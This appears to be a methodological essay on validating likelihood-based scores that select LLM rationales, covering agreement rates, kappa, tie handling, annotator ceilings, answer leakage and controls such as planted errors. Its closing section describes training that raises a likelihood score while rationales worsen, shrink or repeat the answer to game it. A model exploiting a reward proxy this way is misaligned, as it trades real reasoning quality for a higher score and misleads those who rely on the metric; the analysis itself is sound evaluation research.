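The agreement rate on decided pairs should be the main figure, because it measures how often people who prefer one rationale prefer the one the score selected. On its own, it leaves out ties and doesn't show how high it could have been. In the COALITION test, even a score that always found the better rationale might have agreed with a single annotator on only about 86 per cent of decided pairs, because the annotators disagreed with each other. The score's 81 per cent is closer to that limit than to 100, but the limit depends on assumptions that may not hold.

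### What each measure tells

| Measure | Question it answers | COALITION test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on decided pairs | When a judge prefers one rationale, how often did the score select it? | 81% |
| Outcomes over all pairs | How often does the score match the judge, go against the judge, or separate rationales the judge calls equal? | 51%, 12%, 37% |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do two judges agree beyond chance? | 0.51 on which rationale is better |
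| Agreement with a majority vote | How often does the score select the rationale that most judges prefer? | Needs at least three judges |
| AUC | How likely is a correct response to score above an incorrect one? | Needs right-or-wrong labels |
| Rank correlation | How similarly do the score and people order a set of texts? | 0.01 to 0.62, depending on the formula |
| Agreement by score gap | Do people agree with the score more often when the two scores are further apart? | Not published |

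The formula for Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. If the two choices are equally common, p_e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.51 means that the judges agreed on about 75 per cent of pairs.

The same kappa can correspond to a different percentage agreement when one label dominates. Patnaik and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 on whether the final rationale was correct. Their annotators said "correct" 87 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed on about 78 per cent of items by chance, and a kappa of 0.71 implies that they actually agreed on about 94 per cent. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judge labelled whether responses contained a particular violation, and they agreed on 86.7 per cent, also with a kappa of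 0.71. The paper gives both figures for pairs of people too (88.9 per cent and 0.76), so readers can see that the model agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

Verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial", add little. On the usual scale, anything from 0.81 up counts as "almost perfect", but in Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected scores from a biased model judge gave a normal rate of false positives only when the judge's agreement with people was above 0.99.

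AUC and rank correlation can mislead when a researcher pools responses to different questions. Suppose the right and wrong responses to an easy question score 0.95 and 0.90, and those to a hard question score 0.20 and 0.10. Choosing the higher-scoring response to each question gives the right one both times. But the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the right response to the hard question scores below the wrong response to the easy one. Selection only compares responses to the same question, so the researcher should calculate AUC or correlation within each question and then average.

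### What dropping the ties hides

In the reconstructed COALITION counts, the agreement rate is 81 per cent, based on 38 matches and 9 mismatches and excluding 28 ties. The rate would be the same if annotators had called 280 pairs tied, although the score would then mostly be used to choose between rationales that people consider equally good.

Some versions of Kendall's rank correlation have the same problem. Here the matches outnumber the mismatches by 29. Dividing that by the 47 decided pairs gives 0.62, and dividing by all 75 gives 0.39. Tau-b, a common version that adjusts for ties, gives 0.49. Counting every tie that the score breaks as an error gives 0.01. A reported "Kendall's tau" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

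*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows how badly mishandling ties can distort comparisons of machine translation metrics. In its example, people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the top two translations, so it gets 1 of the 15 pairs wrong. Another orders the untied pairs correctly but gives all six translations different scores, so it gets the 6 tied pairs wrong. Three versions of Kendall's tau that an annual translation workshop had used give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first only 0.78. The paper recommends accuracy over all pairs, with correctly predicted ties counted as successes, which gives the first metric 93 per cent and the second 60.

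A likelihood score resembles the second metric because it almost never produces an exact tie. The score's accuracy over all 75 COALITION pairs is 51 per cent. Choosing a rationale at random would be about 31 per cent accurate, and calling every pair a tie would be 37 per cent accurate.

Deutsch and colleagues also propose tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Suppose a threshold turned 20 of the 28 human ties into predicted ties, along with 6 of the 38 matches and 4 of the 9 mismatches. Accuracy over all pairs would rise from 51 to 69 per cent. But the best threshold doesn't always carry over to new data. In Chinese–English translation, it failed to transfer between two years' datasets, perhaps because 23 per cent of pairs were tied in one and 41 per cent in the other. Anyone using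 a threshold for training should therefore test it on pairs they didn't use to set it.

Ties matter for training because DPO needs a winner in every pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested what happens when the winner is barely better. For translation, they had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and ranked them with an automatic quality score. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. In both translation and summarisation, models trained only on clear pairs did better than models trained on both kinds. Adding the tied pairs kept the models closer to their starting point. In theory, if people are equally likely to prefer either text, DPO should leave the relative probability of the two unchanged.

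Likelihood-based selection may do more harm than that, because its choices in tied pairs needn't be random. If it consistently favours, say, rationales that state the answer early, the model will learn to state the answer early, even though people see no improvement. COALITION's training filter can let such pairs through, since a pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 passes if the answer's probability without a rationale was 0.50. (The filter is still valuable. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.6 to 6.3 points on the five datasets.)

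Researchers could discard pairs with small gaps or keep them and label them as ties. Chen and colleagues built two versions of DPO that accept tied pairs and train the model towards no preference between the texts. With these versions, adding ties didn't lower performance. But their ties were pairs with similar automatic scores, and people may call rationales equal even when the likelihood scores are far apart.

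### Agreement at different score gaps

Whether a threshold makes sense depends on how agreement changes with the gap between the two scores. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, has a table showing this. Annotators compared two attempts at the same figure, and the researchers checked these choices against an automatic judge's scores. The table excludes ties, which made up roughly 30 per cent of the annotations.

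| Gap between the two scores | Decided annotations | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 | 306 | 46.7% |
| 2 to 5 | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |
| All | 2,990 | 72.4% |

At the smallest gaps, the automatic judge did no better than chance. Keeping only gaps of 10 or more would raise agreement from 72 to 87 per cent but discard more than half the decided annotations. Nobody has published such a table for COALITION, so we don't know whether its likelihood score follows the same pattern.

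For a likelihood score, the table has to show whether the gaps are in probability or log-probability. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by 0.01 in probability, as do scores of 0.99 and 0.98, but the first pair differs by 0.69 in log-probability and the second by 0.01.

A researcher who wants enough pairs at every gap may oversample the rare gaps, but the overall agreement rate then needs reweighting. If *ReFigBench* had drawn equal numbers from the four bands, the unweighted agreement would have been 65.5 per cent instead of 72.4. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a study of image generation, sampled equally across an automatic judge's scores. Without reweighting, its estimate of the judge's bias for one version of the system would have been off by more than 0.38 points.

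### The limit set by disagreement among people

The COALITION annotators seem to have agreed with each other on about 75 per cent of pairs, but each agreed with the score on about 81 per cent. A simple model explains why they agreed more with the score than with each other.

Suppose that one rationale in each pair is really better by the standard that people share, and that each annotator picks it with probability a. Their errors are independent and equally likely whichever rationale is better. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the kappa of 0.5105 puts their agreement at 0.755, so

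a² + (1 − a)² = 0.755

which gives a = 0.86. If the score picks the better rationale with probability s, independently of the annotators' errors, it agrees with one annotator when both are right or both are wrong:

as + (1 − a)(1 − s) = 0.8085

This gives s = 0.93, so in this model the score picks the better rationale more often than either annotator does. Because it makes fewer errors, it agrees with an annotator more often than the two annotators agree with each other. A score that always picked the better rationale would agree with an annotator 86 per cent of the time, so the observed 81 per cent is close to the maximum.

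A majority vote raises the limit because individual errors partly cancel out. With three annotators of the same accuracy, the majority would be right on 94 per cent of pairs and would agree with the score on 88 per cent. The agreement rate would rise by seven points without any change in the score. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* found a similar pattern with four annotators. The automatic judge's kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 against each person but 0.73 against the majority, which was higher than the kappa between any two people.

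Agreeing with at least one judge is much easier than agreeing with the majority. The score in the model would match at least one of three annotators on 95 per cent of pairs, but a coin toss would do so on 68 per cent. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which a model judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority only 51 per cent of the time. Agreement figures from studies that use different standards aren't comparable.

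Researchers also use "ceiling" to mean either the agreement a typical person reaches or the highest agreement possible. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an upper bound for models from how well single annotators agree with the combined judgements of all annotators. This is the level of a typical person, and a good score can exceed it. In the three-annotator example, one annotator matches the majority on 88 per cent of pairs, even though their own vote counts towards that majority, while a perfect score would match it on 94 per cent. The difference can be much larger when many people rate each item. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a single rater's scores correlated at 0.62 with the consensus, but the highest correlation a perfect scorer could reach was about 0.99.

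### How far to trust the 93 per cent

Patnaik and colleagues don't say which labels they used to calculate the kappa of 0.51. If the labels were "first variant better" and "second variant better", chance agreement is about 50 per cent, as assumed above. But they list this kappa under the name of the measure for alignment with the likelihood score, so the labels may have been "matches the score" and "doesn't match". In that case, because about 81 per cent of judgements matched, chance agreement would be 69 per cent and the annotators would have agreed on about 85 per cent of pairs. Under the model, the annotators would then be 92 per cent accurate and the score 87 per cent, so the annotators would be more accurate than the score, not less.

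The independence assumption may also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general correction for human label errors, allowing different error rates for correct and incorrect items. But it also assumes that, given the correct answer, human errors are independent of the automatic judge's errors on the same item. Fluent mistakes could easily violate this assumption. Suppose that in 10 per cent of pairs the worse rationale is so fluent that both annotators and the score choose it. The published figures would then be consistent with a score that picks the better rationale in only 83 per cent of pairs.

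| Assumptions | Annotators agree with each other | Annotator picks the better rationale | Score picks the better rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kappa from "first" and "second", independent errors | 75% | 86% | 93% |
| Kappa from "matches" and "doesn't match", independent errors | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Kappa from "first" and "second", everyone wrong on 10% of pairs | 75% | 75% | 83% |

In the last row, the likelihood score agrees with annotators more often (81 per cent) than a perfect score would (75 per cent), because it shares their mistakes. Agreement above the supposed limit is therefore a warning sign. *ReFigBench* may be an example. Its annotators agreed with each other on 59.1 per cent of the pairs that more than one of them judged. Under the simple model, this limits any score's agreement with annotators to 71 per cent, but the automatic judge reached 72.4 per cent. The judge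 could share the annotators' mistakes. The difference could also arise because the 59.1 per cent comes from only 154 pairs and may include ties, which the 72.4 per cent excludes.

Mistakes that the annotators share but the score avoids would have the opposite effect, making the 93 per cent too low. The 86 per cent limit is also subject to sampling error, because both annotators decided only about 42 pairs. Even if every assumption held, the limit could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 93 per cent. The model helps explain why 81 per cent could be a good result, but a paper shouldn't report its 93 per cent as a measurement of the score's accuracy.

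### When both choices are reasonable

All these calculations assume that one rationale in each decided pair is really better. Sometimes neither is, because the answer depends on what the reader wants. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* lists completeness and conciseness among the qualities that help predict preferences, and these often conflict. One annotator may prefer a rationale that explains every step and another may prefer a shorter one, without either making a mistake.

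Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases in which a person can consider more than one rating correct. If people must choose one, the data don't show how many would also have accepted the other. Suppose 60 per cent choose rationale A and 40 per cent choose B. They may firmly disagree, or they may all consider both choices reasonable. Most of them would consider selecting B a mistake in the first case, but none would in the second.

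The researchers compared model judges on 11 rating tasks, such as judging relevance and toxicity. On one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came second to last. But when ratings could include every reasonable answer, Claude's decisions about what to filter out were 30 per cent less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. The researchers had no human ratings that included every reasonable answer, so they derived them from the forced choices under a range of assumptions. The experiment therefore shows how misleading forced choices can be, but not how often they mislead.

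If the annotators really agreed on 85 per cent of pairs, this kind of disagreement could explain the COALITION figures without any annotator error. Suppose either choice is reasonable in 30 per cent of decided pairs, and that people's choices and the score's selections are both random on those pairs. The score would then have to be right on 94 per cent of the remaining pairs to reach 81 per cent overall. If the annotators agreed on only 75 per cent, this explanation fails, because the score would have to be right on more than 100 per cent of the remaining pairs.

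A majority vote can hide disagreement among judges. If 60 per cent of people always prefer the fuller rationale and 40 per cent the shorter one, a score that always selects the fuller one will match the majority of a large panel on nearly every pair, but will go against 40 per cent of individual judgements. Publishing how the judges split on each pair makes this disagreement visible.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend offering a clearly defined tie option. COALITION's annotators had a tie option, but their instructions didn't say what to do when each rationale was better in a different way. One solution is to tell judges to choose "tie" whenever a reasonable person could prefer either. Another is to let them mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which takes more effort but separates mistakes from matters of taste. If a researcher has already collected forced choices, it can help to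 ask judges for both a forced choice and all the verdicts they consider reasonable on a small sample. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose a model judge almost as well as with complete data.

### What to report

A paper that checks a likelihood score against people should give at least:

- the number of pairs on which each judge agreed with the score, disagreed with it and declared a tie
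- the agreement rate on decided pairs, with a confidence interval, and whether it refers to single judges or a majority
- how often judges agreed with each other, as a percentage and as kappa, with the number of shared pairs, the labels used and the treatment of ties
- agreement at several sizes of score gap, with the number of pairs at each and the scale of the gap
- the definition of "better" and the instructions for ties
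- each judge's verdict and both likelihood scores for every pair, so that other researchers can calculate any measure the paper leaves out

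## Does agreement show better reasoning, or only a correct answer?

The likelihood score and the judges could agree on 81 per cent of decided pairs even if the quality of the reasoning affected neither. When one rationale ends in the right answer and the other in a wrong one, the first will usually score higher because it gives the scoring model the reference answer. Judges will usually prefer it too, because its answer is right. Agreement on such pairs shows that the score can detect a correct answer, which a much simpler program could also do.

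### Two kinds of pair behind one percentage

The following invented counts show how different results could produce the same agreement percentage. Suppose that in 30 of the 47 decided pairs in the COALITION test, one rationale gave the right answer and the other gave a wrong one, and that in the remaining 17 both gave the same answer. The table shows two ways the 38 matches could be divided between these groups.

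| Final answers | Decided pairs | Matches, case 1 | Matches, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One right, one wrong | 30 | 28 (93%) | 24 (80%) |
| The same | 17 | 10 (59%) | 14 (82%) |
| All | 47 | 38 (81%) | 38 (81%) |

In case 1, the score nearly always picks the right answer but may be no better than a coin toss at comparing reasoning, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for 10 out of 17 runs from 36 to 78 per cent. In case 2, it is equally good at both. Patnaik and colleagues don't report such a split, so their result is compatible with either case. Calculating the split would require no new judgements, only the final answers of the rationales already compared. Even 47 pairs could reveal a gap as wide as the one in case 1, since a gap that wide would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the two true rates were equal.

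The two variants' accuracy figures suggest that in many pairs only one rationale led to the right answer. Llama3-8B answered about 74 per cent of questions correctly, averaged over the five datasets, whether it read the first variant's unrefined rationales or the second's. If the two variants made their errors independently, exactly one rationale would lead to the right answer in about 37 per cent of pairs, or 28 of 75. The real share is probably lower, because two variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Even if the variants never failed on the same question, the share could not exceed 52 per cent, or 39 pairs. It is therefore quite possible that half or more of the 47 decided pairs had only one rationale that led to the right answer, assuming that Llama3-8B gave whichever answer the rationale argued for.

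The two rationales about Sylvie's salary fit neither row of the table, since they end in different amounts, both wrong. Pairs like this should have their own row, because the judge can't choose between the rationales by looking for the right answer.

The split would matter less if right answers nearly always came with sound reasoning. How often they do depends on the model and the task. In the REPS experiment on yes/no questions, GPT-4 accepted only 19 per cent of the right-answer rationales. Flawed reasoning was much rarer in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning, where the answers are numbers and so are much harder to guess than "yes". There, 66 of 996 solutions with right answers (6.6 per cent) scored 3 or less on a ten-point scale that gives 3 points for the answer alone.

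### Rationales that give the answer away

A complete rationale normally ends by stating its answer, which is fine in itself. Answer leakage is a problem when that statement raises the likelihood score but the rest of the text does nothing to support the answer. If the scoring model simply copies the answer it has just read, we can't use the score to distinguish such a rationale from one whose reasoning supports its answer.

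COALITION's rationales often state an answer that the scoring model can copy. Patnaik and colleagues print a table of ten rationales, two from each of the five datasets, and nine name an answer. Five open with it, as in "The correct answer is D. open mind because". However, the models that wrote them had not seen the reference answer, so a rationale could leak the right answer only if the model had found or guessed it. With two options, as in WinoGrande and PIQA, a guess is right half the time.

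The risk is greater when the model writing the rationale sees the reference answer first, as in P2S. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning that models wrote with and without the answer in view. The answer was stated within the first fifth of the reasoning in 48.7 per cent of the texts written with it in view and 36.5 per cent of those written without it. The second figure is surprisingly high. Models that hadn't seen the answer may have guessed it early or mentioned the right number or option by coincidence, so an early mention is only a rough sign of leakage.

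Subtracting the score that the answer gets without a rationale, as Yu and colleagues do, doesn't remove the effect of a rationale that leaks the answer, because the leak raises only the score with the rationale.

### What RORA found, and how it corrects the score

The clearest demonstration comes from small, old models. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested several scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that the REPS researchers also used. They started with human-written facts for each question. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts are that Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They then made three versions that leak the answer: the facts followed by the answer, the question and answer merged into one statement, and the answer alone.

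| Rationale | Plain likelihood gain | RORA | REV | LAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| The same facts, then the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined |

The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Plain likelihood gain is the log-probability of the answer with the rationale minus its log-probability without one. By this measure, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the human-written facts. Its score is close to the maximum of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), which a model gains by going from even odds on a yes/no question to certainty.

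This comparison puts the plain score at a slight disadvantage, because the human-written facts don't state a conclusion and the scoring model has to combine them. The second row is closer to a normal rationale, and it gets the same score as the bare answer. So the plain score fails to distinguish empty rationales from complete ones, but it doesn't necessarily rank the empty ones higher. A selector using it would have to choose based on tiny differences.

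RORA corrects the score in three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. A method called integrated gradients measures how much each word contributes to its predictions, and a program marks the words with the largest average contributions across the dataset. Jiang, Lu and colleagues deliberately use a weak model here because it can't learn to reason and has to rely on giveaways.
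2. A second model rewrites the marked words as they might appear if the answer were "true", and again as if it were "false". The recorded answer stays the same, so in half of the rewritten rationales the giveaway words now point the wrong way.
3. A scoring model trains on all the versions together, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on anything that works in one version and not in another. The marked words are no longer a reliable guide, so the model learns to ignore them. The final score is the log-probability this model gives the answer, minus the log-probability from a model that sees only the question.

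After the correction, the facts score about the same with and without the answer attached, and the bare answer drops to 0.038. The result also holds on ECQA, a collection of human-written explanations for CSQA questions, where the explanations score 1.30 and the bare answers 0.025.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues also compared RORA's scores with human ratings. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama2-7B and Flan-T5 Large) each wrote a rationale for each of 229 StrategyQA questions. For each rationale, three annotators judged whether it supported the answer and, if so, how much information it added beyond the question and answer. RORA's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with these ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV, an earlier score.

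RORA's correlation of 0.36 with the ratings is clearly better than REV's but still weak. It accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and some of the correlation must come from the large differences between the four models. The annotators rated rationales one at a time and were instructed not to judge whether they were factually correct. So the study tests whether RORA tracks how informative a rationale is, which is a narrower question than whether people would call it better.

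The RORA paper doesn't show how much its correction for leakage helped with ordinary rationales. Both the plain likelihood gain and RORA's score ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators did. The paper doesn't report how the plain score correlates with ratings of individual rationales, which would have been the most useful comparison for anyone who selects by likelihood. The plain score clearly fails on rationales that the researchers designed to leak the answer, but capable models may rarely write such rationales.

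### REV, LAS and a disagreement about leakage

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) had tried to solve the same problem by changing the baseline. It merges the question and answer into an uninformative statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator," then measures how much a rationale raises the answer's log-probability when the model already has this statement. A rationale that only repeats the answer should add nothing. But a good rationale may also add nothing, because the statement already contains the answer. On StrategyQA, REV scored the bare answer higher than the human-written facts.

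REV did better on ECQA, where it scored human-written explanations at 0.284 and bare answers at −0.010 in the RORA experiments. In their own check on 230 ECQA questions, Chen, Brahman and colleagues found that REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as crowd workers. However, REV does not account for whether an answer is right. GPT-3's rationales had an average REV score of 0.92 and LaMDA's averaged 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59 per cent.

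Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) splits rationales into two groups according to whether a model can guess the answer from the rationale without seeing the question. It measures how much the rationales improve the model's accuracy in each group, then averages the two results. If every rationale reveals the answer, one group is empty and the score is undefined, as it was for two of the four types in the table. On ECQA the score was defined, but it was higher for bare answers (0.506) than for human-written explanations (0.365).

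Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) argue in *FRAME* that a measure of consistency between a rationale and an answer should score the answer itself highest, since nothing is more consistent with it. For that purpose, the plain score's 0.673 is a success. This view is compatible with considering a high score for the bare answer a mistake, because the two judgements concern different questions. Consistency shows which answer a text supports, and Chan and colleagues accept that this is only part of what makes a rationale good. A selector meant to choose the better explanation has to do more than recognise the answer.

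### Do newer models also rely on the stated answer?

None of the 2026 studies described here repeats RORA's comparison with a current scoring model, but *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close. The study gave weaker open models the reasoning of stronger ones, such as Qwen3-4B. It cut each text into ten segments and showed the weaker model the first segment, then the first two, and so on. In one version, the weaker model had to answer without reasoning further. A likelihood score works in almost the same way, because the program supplies the reference answer immediately after the rationale.

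On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition with whole-number answers, the weaker models relied heavily on seeing the answer in the text. In 94.5 per cent of the cases where a model ever answered correctly, it first did so only after the answer had appeared in the text. The reasoning before that point was rarely enough for the model to answer correctly straight away.

Other tasks gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions that require knowledge, 64.4 per cent of first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the text, probably because the models had some prior knowledge of the subject. On ZebraLogic, which has logic puzzles with many-part answers, 40.1 per cent came before the full answer appeared, but on average 82.8 per cent of the parts had already appeared by the time a model first answered correctly.

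If likelihood scores behave similarly, they mostly detect the stated answer on hard mathematics problems and partly reflect the scoring model's own knowledge on multiple-choice questions. The comparison isn't exact, because Cheng and colleagues recorded only whether the model's most common answer was right. The right answer's likelihood can rise from 0.01 to 0.20 as the reasoning progresses without that answer becoming the most common, so likelihood scores may detect some progress that this experiment missed.

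### Removing the answer before scoring

One control is to delete the answer from both rationales and score them again. Take two invented rationales for the problem about ten dogs:

- Ten dogs at half an hour each need 5 hours a day, and there are 7 days in a week, so the answer is 35.
- Ten dogs are a lot of work, so the answer is 35.

A scoring model will probably give "35" a probability near 1 after either rationale. Removing the last clause from each leaves the first with everything needed to work out the answer and the second with nothing useful. If the score then strongly favours the first, the rest of its text was helping the model predict the answer. The judges should see the shortened versions too.

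*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this control. A program deletes every exact match of a model's answer from its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then answers twice, once from the edited reasoning alone and once from the edited reasoning and the question. If the two answers are the same, the researchers count the reasoning as sufficient. They describe this as a permissive test, because reasoning can pass with steps missing. Wrong reasoning can also pass, since the two answers only have to match each other.

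After training with rewards for correct answers only, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was generally more accurate, but its reasoning was less sufficient by this test on 17 of 40 tasks. Accuracy can therefore rise while reasoning becomes less usable, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

Deleting the answer cleanly is hard. Deleting only exact matches misses paraphrases, and it can also remove a number that the reasoning needs for another purpose. Jiang, Lu and colleagues found in pilot experiments that blanking out words instead of deleting them leaves clues. In English, a blank between an auxiliary verb and a main verb often stands for "not", and models learned to use such patterns.

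Multiple-choice questions are particularly difficult. In the WinoGrande example about an eggplant that is too big for a toaster oven, the answer is the eggplant, which any sensible rationale has to mention. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes measuring how many of the answer's words appear in the reasoning, excluding words already in the question. In this example, that would exclude every word of the answer, so the score would be zero however openly the rationale gave the answer. The paper also warns that a low score doesn't guarantee better reasoning, because models may learn to hide their dependence on the answer. Deleting only the sentence or clause that states the choice is more practical for multiple-choice questions.

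The opposite problem arises on hard mathematics. Once the answer is removed, a scoring model that must answer immediately may get no benefit from even an excellent derivation, as the AIME results suggest. The remedy is to let the model continue reasoning from the shortened text and count how often it reaches the reference answer. When Cheng and colleagues allowed this, 88.1 per cent of first correct answers on AIME came before the text had stated the answer. A capable model may also solve the problem without any rationale, so the researcher needs to measure how often it does. This control takes far more computation than a likelihood score, but it only has to cover the pairs in the human check.

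### Matched pairs, a simpler selector and planted errors

Comparing rationales that reach the same answer avoids deletion. If both are right, neither the judge nor the scoring model can choose by the answer, so agreement above 50 per cent has to come from something else. That could be the quality of the reasoning, but it could also be length or how prominently each rationale states the answer. Both scores may also be so close to 1 that their order is mostly noise.

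A random sample contains few pairs that have the same final answer and that judges can decide. In the invented example, there were 17 among 75. If the true agreement rate on these pairs were 60 per cent, a researcher would need 263 of them to show that agreement beats chance, and would have to show judges roughly 1,160 random pairs to get them. A program can usually extract the final answers beforehand, so the researcher can show judges only pairs with the same answer. If judges decide 17 of every 45 of those, about 700 are enough.

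A second control is a selector that uses only the final answer. It chooses the rationale whose answer matches the reference and picks at random if both or neither do. In case 1 of the invented example, if judges prefer the rationale with the right answer in 28 of the 30 pairs where only one is right, this selector agrees with them on those 28 and on about half of the other 17. That is 36.5 out of 47, or 78 per cent. The likelihood score's 81 per cent is hardly better, and McNemar's test can show whether the difference is more than chance.

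This control is especially important if the judges have seen the reference answer, because they can then use the same shortcut as the simple selector. It also sets a higher baseline than 50 per cent for the agreement rate.

Planted errors test the score more directly. The researcher takes a sound rationale and damages one step while keeping the correct final answer. For the dog problem, the damaged version might say that ten dogs need 50 hours of care a day, and that this makes 35 hours a week. Because the researcher knows which version is worse, they can test the score on thousands of pairs without human judgements. A score that ranks the sound version higher in 95 of 100 pairs is responding to the reasoning, while one that does so in 52 of 100 probably isn't.

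People should still judge a sample of pairs, to confirm that the planted error makes the rationale worse and to see whether they notice it. The edits can also distort the result, for instance if clumsy wording lowers the score more than the error does. Pairs in which the edit only rewords a correct step show how large that effect is. Planted errors may be easier to detect than the ones models make naturally, so good results on them don't replace a test on real pairs.

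### A comparison of correct solutions only

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, built a large dataset entirely from pairs in which both solutions are correct. They had several open models solve mathematics and science problems and kept only reasoning that led to verified correct answers. In early trials that included wrong answers, their model judge gave inconsistent verdicts on pairs where one solution was well reasoned except for a small slip that made the answer wrong, while the other took illogical shortcuts and happened to be right. In such pairs, correctness could outweigh everything else.

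Zhang and colleagues excluded solutions with wrong answers, then had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare the rest on whether they were valid and free of repetition, both in individual steps and in overall structure. The model judged each pair three times in each order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a consistent winner. This produced 103,000 pairs for training and about 1,500 for testing. On a sample of 400 pairs, three human experts agreed with the labels in 90.0 per cent of the judgements that weren't ties.

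People can often agree on which of two correct solutions is better reasoned, at least when the difference is clear. The 90 per cent figure would probably be lower for a random sample of correct pairs, because the researchers had already removed pairs on which the model judge gave inconsistent verdicts, and the calculation leaves out pairs the experts rated as ties.

Two existing models that score reasoning step by step did poorly on the same pairs. One agreed with the labels on 46.3 per cent of the test pairs, slightly worse than chance, and the other on 62.5 per cent. A new model that the researchers trained on their own labels reached 88.6 per cent. The older models may still be able to recognise a faulty step, because the labels also reward concise, well-organised solutions, which those models were not designed to assess. The results show that a score can be good at identifying correct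 solutions but poor at predicting which correct solution people would prefer.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a likelihood score, but they have released their data, so another team could compute one for all the test pairs without hiring anyone. This would be one of the most informative results still missing on likelihood-based selection. However, it would measure agreement with a model's labels, and the human sample covers only 400 pairs.

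### When a correct answer is enough

Someone who only wants a model to answer more questions correctly may not care why the likelihood score works, as long as it reliably picks the rationale that leads to the right answer. For that purpose, low agreement with human judges on pairs with the same answer matters little. COALITION's results support this view. When Patnaik and colleagues replaced the likelihood score with the small model's own ratings, accuracy fell on all five datasets, by 1.4 to 4.6 points.

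However, that model was a weak baseline because small models are bad at judging rationales. The researchers don't compare the likelihood score with a selector that only checks the final answer, which would be easy for answers such as "35" or "B". If that selector led to the same accuracy, the likelihood score would add nothing on these datasets, though it could still be useful where correct answers vary in wording and are hard for a program to recognise.

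The goals of choosing better reasoning and choosing correct answers also overlap. Zhang and colleagues used their new model to choose among 16 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from the 2024 AIME. The model had trained only on correct solutions and judged only the reasoning, yet accuracy rose from 44.7 per cent with a single solution to 64.0 per cent with the chosen one. Better reasoning was evidently more likely to lead to a correct answer. A correct answer is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because it can't be used to choose between two rationales that are both right. People who read rationales as explanations, as Patnaik and colleagues suggest they might, depend on that choice.

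## Does the check still hold after training, or on other tasks and models?

An agreement rate applies only to the rationales, scoring model and kind of answer it was measured on. Training on the score changes the rationales, so high agreement before training doesn't guarantee high agreement afterwards. In some recent experiments, training on likelihood raised the score while the text got worse or the rationales shrank to almost nothing. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have repeated human pairwise comparisons during training on a likelihood score, so we don't know how quickly agreement changes.

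### How training changes the agreement rate

Agreement can fall because a model improves. In case 1 of the invented example above, the score matched the judges on 93 per cent of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, but on only 59 per cent of pairs with the same answer. As a model becomes more accurate, fewer pairs contain a wrong answer. If 10 instead of 30 of the 47 decided pairs had one right and one wrong answer, agreement would fall from 81 to 66 per cent, even though the score matched the judges as often as before on each kind of pair.

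A more worrying cause is a feature that raises the score without making a rationale better. Suppose some rationales repeat their answer several times, which raises the score but annoys judges. The score might agree with judges on 40 per cent of pairs where only one rationale does this, and on 85 per cent of other pairs. Training on the score would make this repetition more common.

| Rationales that repeat the answer | Pairs in which only one does | Agreement |
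| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9.5% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 80.7% |

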